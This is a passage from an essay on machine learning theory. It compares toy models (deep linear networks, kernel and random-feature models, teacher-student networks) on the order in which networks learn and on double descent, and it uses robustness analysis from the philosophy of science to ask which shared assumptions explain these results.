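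The two orders often coincide. If the correct weights are similar in size, a direction in which the inputs vary a lot also has a large s. The agreement then depends on a property of the dataset, which theorists should list among the conditions of the result.

Networks also learn randomly labelled data more slowly than real data, and both models reproduce this, for different reasons. *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) explains it for deep linear networks. Randomizing the outputs while keeping their variance spreads that variance from a few strong modes over many weak ones, which take longer to learn. In a kernel model, changing the labels does not change any λ, but random labels contain fast and slow patterns in roughly equal measure, whereas real labels usually consist mostly of fast ones.

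### The plateau in teacher-student networks

A student network with sigmoidal units also learns in stages. During the plateau, it has learned only what the teacher's units have in common. It learns how they differ once its own units specialize.

This plateau looks like the one in a deep linear network between two modes, but the causes differ. A deep linear network plateaus because its weights for the next mode are tiny, and the plateau lasts longer when the starting weights are smaller. The sigmoidal students that Goldt and colleagues trained started with weights of ordinary size. They plateaued because each student's units were nearly interchangeable, and units with the same overlaps receive nearly the same updates.

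Specialization also depends on the activation function. When Goldt and colleagues trained the first layer of a student with five hidden units on a teacher with two, a sigmoidal student specialized, but a ReLU student ended up with all of its units overlapping with the teacher's units. The teacher's units also can't be ranked by strength, because in the standard set-up they all have the same second-layer weight. The model therefore has two stages, in which the student learns shared structure and then individual structure, but no number like s or λ that orders the components.

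*SGD learning on neural networks (2023)* analyses another way for networks to learn in stages, based on how the terms of the target function build on one another. Suppose the target is a sum of products of a few input coordinates. Its leap is the largest number of new coordinates that the network has to learn at once, if it learns the terms in the order that makes this number smallest. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each term adds one new coordinate, while x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3. The paper conjectures that training time grows as a power of the number of input coordinates, with an exponent that depends on the leap, and proves a special case for two-layer networks on normally distributed inputs.

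On this account, a network learns x₁x₂x₃ much faster if the target also contains the shorter terms. A kernel model whose kernel treats all coordinates alike learns x₁x₂x₃ at the same speed whether or not the shorter terms are present. A deep linear network can't represent the product, so it gives no result to compare.

### Tests of stage-like learning in nonlinear networks

Lampinen and Ganguli ran a test that stays close to the derivation. Their teacher was a linear network with 100 inputs, 50 outputs and either one or three modes, and they added noise to its outputs. In a network of this size, the noise creates additional modes with strengths of up to 1.71. A teacher mode of strength 3 has strength 3.25 in the noisy data. A deep linear student with starting strength 0.001 has learned half of that mode at time 1.24, but doesn't learn half of the strongest noise mode until time 2.18. Its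 test error falls in steps as it learns the teacher's modes and rises again when it starts learning the noise. In this model, the bias toward learning strong modes first helps generalization because the student learns the signal before the noise.

Lampinen and Ganguli then trained nonlinear students on the same tasks, with one or three hidden layers of leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. The error again fell in steps, levelled off if the signal was strong, and later rose. But the nonlinear networks, especially the deeper ones, began to overfit earlier than the linear theory predicts. They suggest that noise modes in a nonlinear network can piggyback on signal modes already learned. Learning still happened in stages with the new activation function, but the networks probably no longer learned each mode separately.

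Lampinen and Ganguli kept the linear teacher and the uncorrelated inputs, so they could attribute the difference to the activation function. For the same reason, their experiment can't show what happens with photographs.

### Tests with linear classifiers

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) asked how much of a real network's early success a linear classifier can explain. They trained convolutional networks (the standard architecture for images) to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, animals from objects in CIFAR-10, and the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. They also trained a fully connected network on an artificial task in 100 dimensions.

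Their measure uses mutual information, I(F; Y), the amount that a classifier's predictions F reveal about the correct labels Y. If L stands for the predictions of a linear classifier, the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for is

μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

The last term is the information the network's predictions give about Y once the linear classifier's predictions are known. If μ equals I(F; Y), the network's predictions add no information about Y to the linear classifier's.

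Across the tasks, μ stayed close to I(F; Y) until the network matched the linear classifier's accuracy, after which the network became more accurate. On the task of separating the first five classes from the last five, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's success at the point where their accuracies matched. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have accounted for 31%.

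The comparison on this task is somewhat biased in favour of the hypothesis. Several linear classifiers do about equally well on it, so the researchers searched for the one that best fitted the network, but they did not fit the random classifier to anything. On the other tasks they used the single best linear classifier, which they could identify without looking at the network, so the result does not depend on the search.

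It is less clear which toy model the result supports. A deep linear network computes a linear function throughout training, so it cannot show that networks learn linear functions before nonlinear ones. Kernel models can learn in that order if linear functions have the largest eigenvalues, which depends on the kernel and the data. Nakkiran and colleagues did not propose a general measure of complexity, and they acknowledged that the right one may depend on the algorithm, the architecture and the starting weights.

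### Tests with the statistics of the inputs

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) define simplicity by the data instead of the function the network learns. The simplest statistics of a class of images are the mean of each pixel and the covariance of each pair of pixels. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at a time. Refinetti and colleagues conjecture that a classifier uses the means first, then the covariances, and higher-order statistics only later.

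They derived this order for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of points. They expanded the training equation in powers of the weights and found that the weights first point along the difference between the class means, then rotate to account for the covariances within each class. After that, fourth-order statistics push them closer to the best solution. The boundary between the classes is a straight line at every stage, so by the standard of Nakkiran and colleagues, the neuron never learns a more complex function. It does use more complex information to decide where the line should go.

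The derivation does not extend even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues tested the conjecture experimentally on larger networks. They built three imitations of CIFAR-10. One consisted of normally distributed "images" with the correct mean and covariance for each class. The other two came from image generators and also reproduced higher-order statistics, one more faithfully than the other. They trained copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, from the same starting weights, one copy on the real images and one on each imitation, and tested all of them on real images.

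The copy trained on normally distributed images kept pace with the original for about 50 steps, and the copies trained on the generated images did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Refinetti and colleagues saw the same progression in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and an image transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet18 pretrained on another image collection, so the progression does not depend on random starting weights.

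Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two networks use the same information. The researchers also lacked a clean sequence of imitations above second order, because no distribution has, say, exactly the third-order statistics of the real images and nothing beyond them. They were also puzzled that networks trained on the two generated datasets performed alike for much longer than a strict reading of the conjecture would allow, even though the datasets' third- and fourth-order statistics probably differ. Perhaps only some higher-order statistics matter at that stage.

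Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they adjusted images from one class so that each pixel's range of values matched that of another class. A dog photograph given the pixel statistics of goldfish pictures still looks like a dog to a person, with slightly redder fur. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 tended to assign these altered images to the new class between roughly steps 16 and 4,096 of training, most often around step 512.

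In another test they generated images that matched a class's means and covariances but were otherwise as random as possible. The networks classified these images well early in training and later lost that ability. This is stronger evidence than a match between accuracy curves, because the researchers changed the statistics directly and the classifications changed with them.

The loss of this ability does not necessarily contradict the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that a network retains what it learned in its linear phase. They measured retention on real images, which carry statistics of every order. A network can still classify those images correctly after it has come to depend on higher-order statistics that the artificial images lack.

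Belrose and colleagues also extended the idea to text, where the counterparts of means and covariances are the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of tokens. They tested the Pythia language models on text sampled from these frequencies. As with the image classifiers, the loss on this text fell early in training and then rose, but unlike with the classifiers, it later fell again. They attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model picks up the regularities of a text while processing it.

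Refinetti and colleagues' theoretical explanation is more tentative. They write the average loss as a sum of terms, one for each statistic of the data, and argue that the low-order terms are larger at the start and become important sooner. This assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the input. It is plausible, but not proven, that the higher-order terms grow in sequence. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions (2025)* nonetheless cites their conjecture as support for its own account of how networks use correlations in data.

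### The average answer first

A network can also reduce its error without using the input, by always giving the same output. For squared error, the best constant output is the average of the labels. Rubruck and colleagues studied linear networks with bias terms, which are adjustable constants added to a layer's output and work like an extra input that always equals 1. They proved that, for data with a certain symmetry, the bias term makes the constant component the strongest mode, so a deep linear network learns it first.

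They also calculated the neural tangent kernel of such a network early in training and found that the bias terms add a constant to it. This raises the eigenvalue of the constant component, so the kernel calculation also predicts that the network learns this component first. Here the two families agree on which component comes first as well as on the existence of an order, and for the same reason.

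Convolutional networks behaved as the theory predicts on a task with eight classes of handwritten digits and labels arranged in a hierarchy. Their outputs for every image first moved towards the average label and only then began to differ between images. When the researchers removed the bias terms, the linear networks stopped showing this effect, but the convolutional networks still did. The researchers then copied each class of digits into a separate part of a larger image, so that images from different classes no longer overlapped, and the effect disappeared in the convolutional networks too. Ordinary digit images resemble each other enough to supply a shared component, so either the bias terms or the similarity between images is enough to produce the early constant phase.

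People who learned over three days to match planets to plants, a version of the task, showed a similar early bias. Rubruck and colleagues could not tell which of the two causes produced the bias in people, and they describe their comparisons between linear and nonlinear learners as qualitative.

### What the families share

| Model family | What it learns early | What sets the order | How learning progresses |
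|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks with small starting weights | Modes with strong input-output correlation | s, which depends on inputs and labels | Long delay, then a sudden rise |
| Linearized networks and kernel regression | Label patterns with large eigenvalues | λ, which depends on inputs and kernel | Fastest at the start, then slower and slower |
| Teacher-student networks with sigmoidal units | What the teacher's units have in common | Symmetry between hidden units | Plateau, then a sharp drop |
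| Small transformers on artificial data | Often a crude rule of thumb | The mixture of training examples | Stages that can shrink or vanish as the mixture changes |

The last row rests on the transformers, described earlier, that learned to compare countries by area or GDP.

In all four families, a network trained by gradient descent generally learns some parts of its task before others, in an order that the data and the architecture largely determine. But linear regression on whitened inputs learns every component at the same rate, and so does a deep linear network if all its modes are equally strong. The robust theorem therefore holds only when the components of the task differ in whatever quantity determines how fast the network learns them.

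That condition makes the theorem nearly a tautology. If "simple" means "what the network learns early", no experiment could contradict the claim that networks learn simple things first. Each toy model avoids this problem on its own, because the theorist can calculate s, λ or the leap before training starts. But none of these quantities orders the components in all four families. The results for the constant component come closest to agreeing across the families. Even these depend on bias terms or overlapping inputs, and they have no counterpart in the sigmoidal teacher-student model, where the average label is zero.

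The model families also differ in how abruptly they learn. Deep linear and sigmoidal teacher-student networks learn suddenly, whereas kernel models do not, because their kernel stays fixed. Simon and colleagues report that small starting weights, greater depth, noisier gradient estimates and a penalty on large weights strengthen networks' tendency to learn a task piece by piece. This is consistent with sudden learning depending on how a network trains, so theorists have reason to state the conditions for it instead of attributing it to neural networks in general.

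Simon and colleagues also write that the bias in linear networks "closely mirrors" the behaviour of nonlinear ones. The experiments broadly support this, but the tests on image classifiers measured agreement with a linear classifier or reliance on low-order statistics, not s. A test of the exact claim would measure s for each component of a natural dataset and check whether a nonlinear network learns the components at times proportional to 1/s. Saxe and colleagues came close to this when they tracked seven modes of different strength in a nonlinear network with S-shaped units. But they built their dataset from 32 uncorrelated input patterns and a branching tree of features, so it had the whitened inputs that the formula requires and that photographs lack.

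## Finding the assumption behind a shared result, tested on double descent

Double descent is a better test case for robustness analysis than the order in which networks learn, because several model families produce nearly the same curve and theorists can calculate where it comes from.

Statistics textbooks long taught that a model's error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as the model grows. A small model misses real patterns, a large one fits noise in its training data, and the best model lies in between. In double descent, the curve continues past the U. Test error rises to a peak at the size where the model can only just fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further. Theorists call an exact fit interpolation and the smallest size that allows it the interpolation threshold.

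Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named the double descent curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one experiment, they fitted 10,000 handwritten digits with random features, the outputs of a hidden layer whose random weights never change, and trained only the last layer, by least squares. Test error followed the U until there were 10,000 features, one for each training example, when the model classified new digits no better than chance. With more features it recovered and eventually beat the best of the small models. The physicist Manfred Opper had already described the effect in the 1990s, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out.

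In double descent, error peaks near the threshold, falls beyond it, and ends up lower for the largest models than for the best small one. These three results need different assumptions.

### How to look for a common core

In Weisberg's procedure, the theorist looks for the common core once several models have given the same result. Listing the assumptions the models share isn't enough, because some of them may not affect the result. Most of the models below use squared error, for example, but that alone doesn't make squared error the cause of the peak. The theorist has to change one candidate assumption at a time. An assumption belongs to the core if the result disappears without it and survives when the other assumptions change. The evidence is stronger if the theorist can also find a quantity in the calculation that controls the result, and show that changing it moves the result by the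 predicted amount.

The search can still go wrong. The theorist may describe the core too narrowly, in terms that fit only the first model studied. Two curves may also have the same shape for different reasons, so that there is no shared core to find. Research on double descent contains examples of both.

### Deriving the peak in linear regression

Take n training examples with p features each and write them as the rows of an n × p data matrix X. The labels are

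y = Xβ + ε

where β holds the true weights and ε is independent noise with variance σ². If p is smaller than n, least squares picks out a single best set of weights. If p is larger, infinitely many sets fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights ends at the same solution, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, show.

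The singular value decomposition splits X into independent directions. Moving the weights by one unit along direction k changes the training outputs by dₖ, the singular value of that direction. Regression runs this in reverse, so to fit a change of size c in the labels it has to move the weights by c/dₖ. The noise has variance σ² along every direction, and so adds an expected squared error to the weights of

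σ² Σₖ 1/dₖ²

where the sum covers the nonzero singular values. If the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, this is also what the noise adds to the test error, measured against the noise-free labels.

Two training examples are enough to show the effect. Suppose the correct label is the first feature, which equals 1 in both examples, and noise has turned the second label into 1.1. With this feature alone, regression averages the labels and gives a weight of 1.05. Now add a useless second feature that equals 0 in the first example and 0.1 in the second. Weights of 1 and 1 fit both labels exactly, but the second weight should be 0. An error of 0.1 in a label has become an error of 1 in a weight, because the new feature barely differs between the two examples and needs a large weight to account for the difference between their labels. With a third feature that equals 1 in the first example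 and −1 in the second, the minimum-norm weights are about 1.05, 0.05 and −0.05, so all the errors are small again.

The same reasoning gives the size of the noise term when the features are random. Below the threshold, the variance of each weight is σ² divided by the squared length of whatever part of its feature the other features cannot reproduce. A feature's column in X has n entries, and the other p − 1 columns can reproduce p − 1 dimensions of it, which leaves a squared length of about n − p. The p weights together contribute about σ²p/(n − p). Above the threshold, the argument applies to the rows of X instead of the columns, because a matrix and its transpose have the same nonzero singular values. Swapping n and p gives

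noise term ≈ σ²p/(n − p) for p < n,  and  σ²n/(p − n) for p > n

Hastie and colleagues state these formulas as exact limits for large n and p with a fixed ratio. Above the threshold there is also a loss of signal. The n training inputs span only n of the p directions, and the minimum-norm solution sets the weights in all other directions to zero. If r² is the sum of the squared true weights, this loss comes to r²(1 − n/p). With n = 100, σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the formulas give:

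| Features p | Smallest nonzero singular value, roughly \|√n − √p\| | Noise term | Lost signal | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.6 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The noise term is large exactly where the smallest singular value is close to zero. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, also uses the smallest singular value to explain where the peak occurs and the shape of the curve.

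If the number of features is fixed and examples are added, the error passes through the same peak, this time starting from the side with more features than examples. With p = 100 features, going from 50 to 90 examples raises the noise term from 1 to 9 and the total error from 3.5 to 9.5. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this version of the effect.

### What the simplest model leaves out

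The error in the table peaks and then falls, but the model with 50 features has lower error than every larger one. There is no first descent, since the error would be lower still with fewer than 50 features. If σ² is zero, the peak disappears.

Hastie and colleagues recovered the missing parts by changing the data. In one variant, the labels also depend on features that the model is not given. These hidden features act as noise, so the peak no longer requires label noise. Adding features now has a benefit because it gives the model more of what determines the label, and the lowest error can lie beyond the threshold if the hidden part is large enough. In another variant, the many observed features are all noisy readings of a few underlying variables that determine the correct label. Each additional feature improves the estimate of those variables. For natural choices of the parameters, the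 error still peaks at the threshold but falls steadily beyond it, and the best model is the largest.

The peak needs small singular values and something in the labels that the model cannot represent. The claim that bigger models are better also needs an assumption about the data. A theorist who treated double descent as a single result would miss that the simplest model lacks this assumption, even though the claim is the most interesting part of double descent for understanding why large networks work.

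### Random features, kernels and linearized networks

Hastie and colleagues also replaced the random linear features with the outputs of a random nonlinear layer. For a particular class of activation functions, they proved that the error approaches the same limit as with normally distributed features, an example of Gaussian equivalence. Mei and Montanari then worked out the full error curve for random features. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the error peaks when the number of random features equals the number of examples. As the number of features grows further, the error approaches that of kernel regression, which corresponds to infinitely many features. In the experiment on handwritten digits, kernel regression did better than any finite number of features.

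Linearized networks fit the same scheme, with the derivative of the output with respect to each weight as a feature. Hastie and colleagues point out that a network in lazy training therefore ends at the minimum-norm solution of a least-squares problem with random features.

Linear regression, random features and linearized networks thus agree closely, even on the location of the peak, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because they differ only in how they fill in the data matrix X. After that, they solve the same problem by the same method, and any of them would give a peak if X had small singular values and the labels contained something for those values to amplify. Their agreement shows that the peak doesn't depend on a particular source of features, but not what happens when the features change during training. Hastie and colleagues warn that learning X "could significantly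 change some aspects" of the behaviour.

### Why the number of parameters is the wrong core

In all the examples so far, the peak comes where the number of parameters equals the number of examples. That doesn't establish the equality as the common core, though many plots of double descent make it look that way by putting the parameter count on the horizontal axis.

A model with redundant features can have more parameters than examples and still be unable to fit the data exactly. If 50 features are each entered three times and the model is fit to 100 examples, it has 150 parameters, but X has only 50 independent columns. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) uses this kind of redundancy to move the threshold of a linear regression at will. It also explains why the test error of networks with K outputs, trained on squared error, peaks near Kn parameters instead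 of n. Each example imposes K conditions on the weights of such a network.

*Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) found that the test error of a single model, with P random features of D-dimensional inputs, can peak when the number of examples equals D and again when it equals P. Label noise alone accounts for the peak at D, whereas the peak at P also depends on the random starting weights. The peak at D fades as the activation function becomes more strongly nonlinear. A theorist who saw only one of the peaks could easily misidentify its cause. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) constructs linear regressions whose test error peaks away from the interpolation point, while the model still has fewer parameters than examples.

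A small singular value is a better candidate for the core than any count, since it explains why the count usually works. Random matrices tend to have a singular value near zero when they have as many rows as columns, but not when their dimensions are very unequal. In engineering, *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2026) describes the same kind of peak in the reconstruction of sea surface temperatures from a few sensors, without a neural network. Its conditions for the peak also involve the extreme amplification of a bad signal.

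### Networks that train all their weights

Belkin and colleagues also trained both layers of two-layer networks on 4,000 handwritten digits with ten output classes. Test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, the number of examples times the number of outputs. A network of this kind has that many parameters at about 50 hidden units. Small networks are hard to train reliably, so below this threshold they started each network from the weights of the next smaller one, while above it they used random starting weights. This change falls exactly at the peak, which makes the main plot hard to interpret. When they used random starting weights throughout, the results were much noisier, but they could still make out the double descent.

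Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, provided broader evidence. They varied the width of ResNet18s and of five-layer convolutional networks, and the size of transformers that translate between languages, while keeping the training procedure the same. To add label noise, they gave a fixed share of the training images a random wrong label. The main results were:

- On CIFAR-10 with 10% to 20% label noise, both types of image network had a clear peak. Without added noise, the error only levelled off around the threshold.
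- On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, both types had a peak even without added noise.
- The translation transformers had a peak without added noise. Some of them did worse after training on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000, because the larger dataset had moved the peak to their size.

Label noise, additional examples and data augmentation (training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images) all make the training data harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. Longer training can also take a network past the threshold. Large ResNets trained on noisy labels improved, got worse around the time they began to fit the data, and then improved again.

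To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. They conjecture that more complexity helps when this number is well below or well above n, the number of training examples, and may help or hurt when the two are close. Their experiments support this, but the conjecture doesn't specify how wide the range around n is or explain why the peak occurs there. They call the mechanism in deep networks an open question, though they believe it resembles the one in linear models.

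Some direct evidence supports that resemblance. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a network's loss with respect to its weights, describes how the loss curves in each direction. In linear regression its nonzero eigenvalues are dₖ²/n, so a singular value near zero corresponds to a direction in which the loss is almost flat. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* attributes the peak in nonlinear networks to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian approaching zero at the threshold. This is a stronger link than a similar curve, because it compares the quantity that produces the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues also report that averaging several separately trained networks helps most near the threshold, as expected if each network had amplified the noise in its own way.

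Even so, *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) concludes that nobody has shown any existing framework to explain the phenomenon in full generality.

### What removes the peak

If small singular values produce the peak, anything that stops regression from dividing by them should remove it. Ridge regression does this by adding a penalty λ times the sum of squared weights. In place of 1/dₖ, the factor that multiplies the noise along direction k becomes

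dₖ/(dₖ² + nλ)

With nλ = 1, a direction with singular value 0.1 multiplies the noise by 0.1, instead of by 10 without the penalty. For a direction with singular value 10, the factor is about 0.1 either way. The penalty therefore suppresses the directions that would amplify the noise most and barely changes the useful ones.

Hastie and colleagues found that when the features are uncorrelated, a model with the best penalty λ beats the minimum-norm solution at every size. In the variant with hidden features, the tuned model does best near p = n, where the untuned model does worst. The exception is the variant with a few underlying variables, where the best penalty shrinks to zero for very large p.

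Early stopping works in a similar way. Under gradient flow, regression learns direction k at a speed proportional to dₖ², so a direction with singular value 0.5 takes 400 times as long as one with singular value 10. Stopping early therefore fits the strong directions and barely fits the weak ones. Advani and Saxe pointed out in 2017 that double descent does not appear with optimal early stopping. Nakkiran and colleagues mostly agree, but they report a ResNet on CIFAR-100 that kept its peak even with optimal early stopping.

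These findings help explain why practitioners rarely see the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak is generally absent from studies of how language models and image transformers improve with size. Large language models are also trained on trillions of tokens but have hundreds of billions of weights, so by the counting argument they would fall well short of the threshold.

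Image generators show a similar result. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the peak both in random-feature theory and in networks trained on 2,048 photographs of faces. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and in the theory the peak fades as the number of noisy versions of each image grows. Ordinary training draws new noise at every step, so the peak should be hardest to see in practice.

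### The case that the curve combines two axes

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the non-neural examples that Belkin and colleagues had used to argue that double descent is widespread. They found that in each example, the method of adding parameters changes partway along the horizontal axis.

Decision trees are the clearest case. The original experiment first added leaves to a single tree until it fitted its training data. A single tree cannot usefully grow beyond that, so the experiment then averaged more and more full-grown trees. Curth and colleagues plotted the two changes separately. Adding leaves gave a test error curve that was U-shaped or that fell and flattened, and adding trees only lowered the error. The second descent began where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and switching earlier could move or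 remove the peak. Boosting, which adds small trees in sequence to correct earlier errors, behaved the same way.

They found a hidden switch in linear regression. Beyond the threshold, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to building n combined features from all p original ones, without using the labels, and then fitting n weights to them. So the number of fitted weights stops growing at n, and additional features only improve the combinations. When they varied the number of fitted weights and the number of additional features separately, they could move the peak or produce several. They also defined an effective number of parameters, based on how a model uses its training labels to predict new cases. Measured this way, complexity stops rising beyond the threshold, and the curves fold back into a U.

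For linear regression, this account is compatible with the derivation from singular values. Fitting fewer than n combined features drops the weakest directions, which amplify the noise, so the peak moves, as expected. Curth and colleagues dispute that the second descent contradicts the traditional view that error follows a U-shaped curve as complexity grows. Whether it does depends on how one measures complexity. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) proposes another measure, under which the second descent still appears for random features, random forests and linear regression. The same paper suggests that the two-layer network's curve on handwritten digits may be an artifact of the change in starting weights.

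Trees are a more serious problem for the common core. Growing a tree involves no division by singular values, and the error falls because of averaging. A core broad enough to cover both trees and regression, such as "an exact fit that is sensitive to noise, followed by something that reduces the sensitivity", is too vague to predict the height or location of a peak. It is better to leave trees out and accept that their similar curve has a different cause. The objection is weaker for the deep networks of Nakkiran and colleagues, who varied only the width and kept the rest of the procedure fixed.

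### A result that needs no depth

The robust theorem is narrower than the usual description of double descent. Other things equal, a model will have high test error if it fits noisy or partly unexplained labels exactly and some direction in its data is so weak that an exact fit requires very large weights along it. Adding parameters or removing examples will lower the error if doing so strengthens the weakest direction. The theorem does not apply to models trained with tuned penalties or early stopping, because they do not fit the labels exactly.

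The theorem doesn't involve layers, nonlinear functions or learned features, so it applies to many models, but this also limits what it can explain. Each time theorists found the peak in another model, they could drop another assumption, and finding it in linear regression showed that the peak doesn't require depth. The theorem may explain why a medium-sized ResNet does worse than both a smaller and a larger one. It can't explain why a deep network classifies photographs better than kernel regression, because kernel methods with finitely many features have the same peak, and a shared property can't explain a difference.

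*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* draws a positive conclusion from the same fact. It shows the curves of a ResNet18 and a linear model side by side, and argues that double descent is no reason to think that deep networks generalize by principles of their own. The toy model is useful here because the linear calculations show that the second descent doesn't require a special property of deep networks, as one might have thought without them.

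Theorists who want to know what is special about deep networks need results that fail in linear regression. One such result is the long plateau followed by a sudden rise in deep linear networks. It requires a hidden layer and small starting weights, so it appears in fewer models than the double descent peak and is therefore more useful for understanding what a hidden layer contributes.

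## How independent the model families are

Linear regression, random features and linearized networks all produce the double descent peak by solving the same least-squares problem, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate results would be. Judging other agreements this way requires a definition of independence, which could mean that the models rest on different assumptions or that their errors are statistically unrelated. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that neither definition fits how scientists reason, and that a new model adds support when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results.

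### Assumptions the families share

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call lines of evidence ontically independent if they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. They write about experiments and set models aside, but a theorist can list a model's assumptions more easily than an experimenter can list an instrument's.

| Model | Loss | Training rule | Inputs | Starting weights | Trained layers |
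|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Squared | Gradient descent to the end | Random, usually uncorrelated | Zero | One |
| Random features | Squared | Least squares | Random, often normal | Random first layer that never changes | Last of two |
| Linearized networks and kernel regression | Squared | Gradient flow | Any | Large width or output scale | All, to first order only |
| Deep linear networks, exact curves | Squared | Gradient flow | Whitened | Small | Two |
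| Teacher-student networks | Squared | One fresh example per step | Normal | Ordinary | First or both of two |
| Small transformers | Log loss on the next token | Stochastic gradient steps | Invented text | Ordinary | One to twelve transformer layers |

All the model families except the transformers use squared error. Whether this shared loss matters depends on the result. A plateau caused by small starting weights, for example, should appear with either squared loss or log loss. For a label y of 1 or −1 and a network whose output f is still close to zero, the slope of the squared loss ½(y − f)² with respect to f is about −y, and the slope of the log loss ln(1 + e^(−yf)) is about −y/2, so both losses push the output towards the label.

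The two losses behave differently at the end of training. Squared error reaches zero at an exact fit, and training stops there. Log loss never reaches zero, so a network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its weights. Simon and colleagues cite work showing that certain networks trained this way approach the solution with the widest margin between classes. A linearization is accurate only near the starting weights, so a theorist who compared only squared-error models could wrongly conclude that a lazy network stays lazy however long it trains.

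Other shared assumptions matter even less. Under squared error, a deep linear network depends on its inputs only through their variances and correlations, so it makes no difference whether the inputs are normally distributed.

Stegenga and Menon make a similar point about evidence. Any two experiments share some background theory, which does no harm if the theory is well established, but is a problem if the shared assumptions might be wrong. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a structure they called the mesosome inside bacteria, using both light and electron microscopes and several ways of fixing the cells. Their methods shared a technique for preparing the samples, and most scientists now think the preparation created the mesosomes.

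A conclusion can still be true when all the evidence for it shares a weak point. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty reported six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that turned harmless bacteria into virulent ones. Critics objected that all six depended on the same extract, which might have contained up to 5% protein undetected. The criticism was fair, but the substance did turn out to be DNA.

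### From wide networks to linear regression

Listing models' assumptions can make the models look more different than they are. For example, linearized networks and linear regression are in separate rows of the table, but a chain of mathematical results connects them.

The chain starts with a wide network that adds up the outputs of m hidden units and divides the sum by √m, the scaling Jacot and colleagues used for their infinite-width limit. Changing one weight by a small amount then changes the output by about 1/√m times that amount. If all the units move in a helpful direction, each weight needs to move only about 1/√m to change the output by 1, because m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01. The features barely change, so the network behaves like its linearization.

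This step depends on the scaling. If the network divides by m instead, each weight has to move by about 1 to produce the same change, however wide the network is. Simon and colleagues describe this limit, in which infinitely wide networks learn features, so width alone does not turn a network into a kernel model.

The next link is exact. A linearized network is linear regression on the features φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀), which are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, and its kernel is K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). If the weight changes start at zero, gradient descent only ever adds multiples of the training examples' features, so the final change has the form

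w = Σᵢ cᵢ φ(xᵢ)

To fit the labels exactly, the coefficients have to satisfy Kc = y, where K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The prediction for a new input x is then Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), which is the formula for kernel regression without a penalty.

Linear regression and kernel regression make the same prediction in a small example. The features are (1, x), so the kernel is 1 + xx′, and the two training examples have labels 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1. Linear regression gives the line 1 + 2x, which predicts 5 at x = 2. Kernel regression solves c₁ + c₂ = 1 and c₁ + 2c₂ = 3, which gives c₁ = −1 and c₂ = 2. The kernel values between x = 2 and the training inputs are 1 and 3, so the prediction is −1 + 6 = 5. This equivalence holds for any kernel that theorists use, though the number of features may be infinite.

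### Replacing features with normal variables

Random features add a further link. The feature g(w·x) is a nonlinear function of the input, which makes it hard to analyse. Under certain conditions, theorists can replace it with

μ₀ + μ₁(w·x) + μ₂z

where z is normal noise that has nothing to do with the input. The constants depend on the activation function g. They match the feature's average, its correlation with w·x and its remaining variance. For a ReLU unit with weights of length 1 and standard normal inputs, they are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30. The linear part then accounts for 73% of the feature's variance, and the rest becomes noise.

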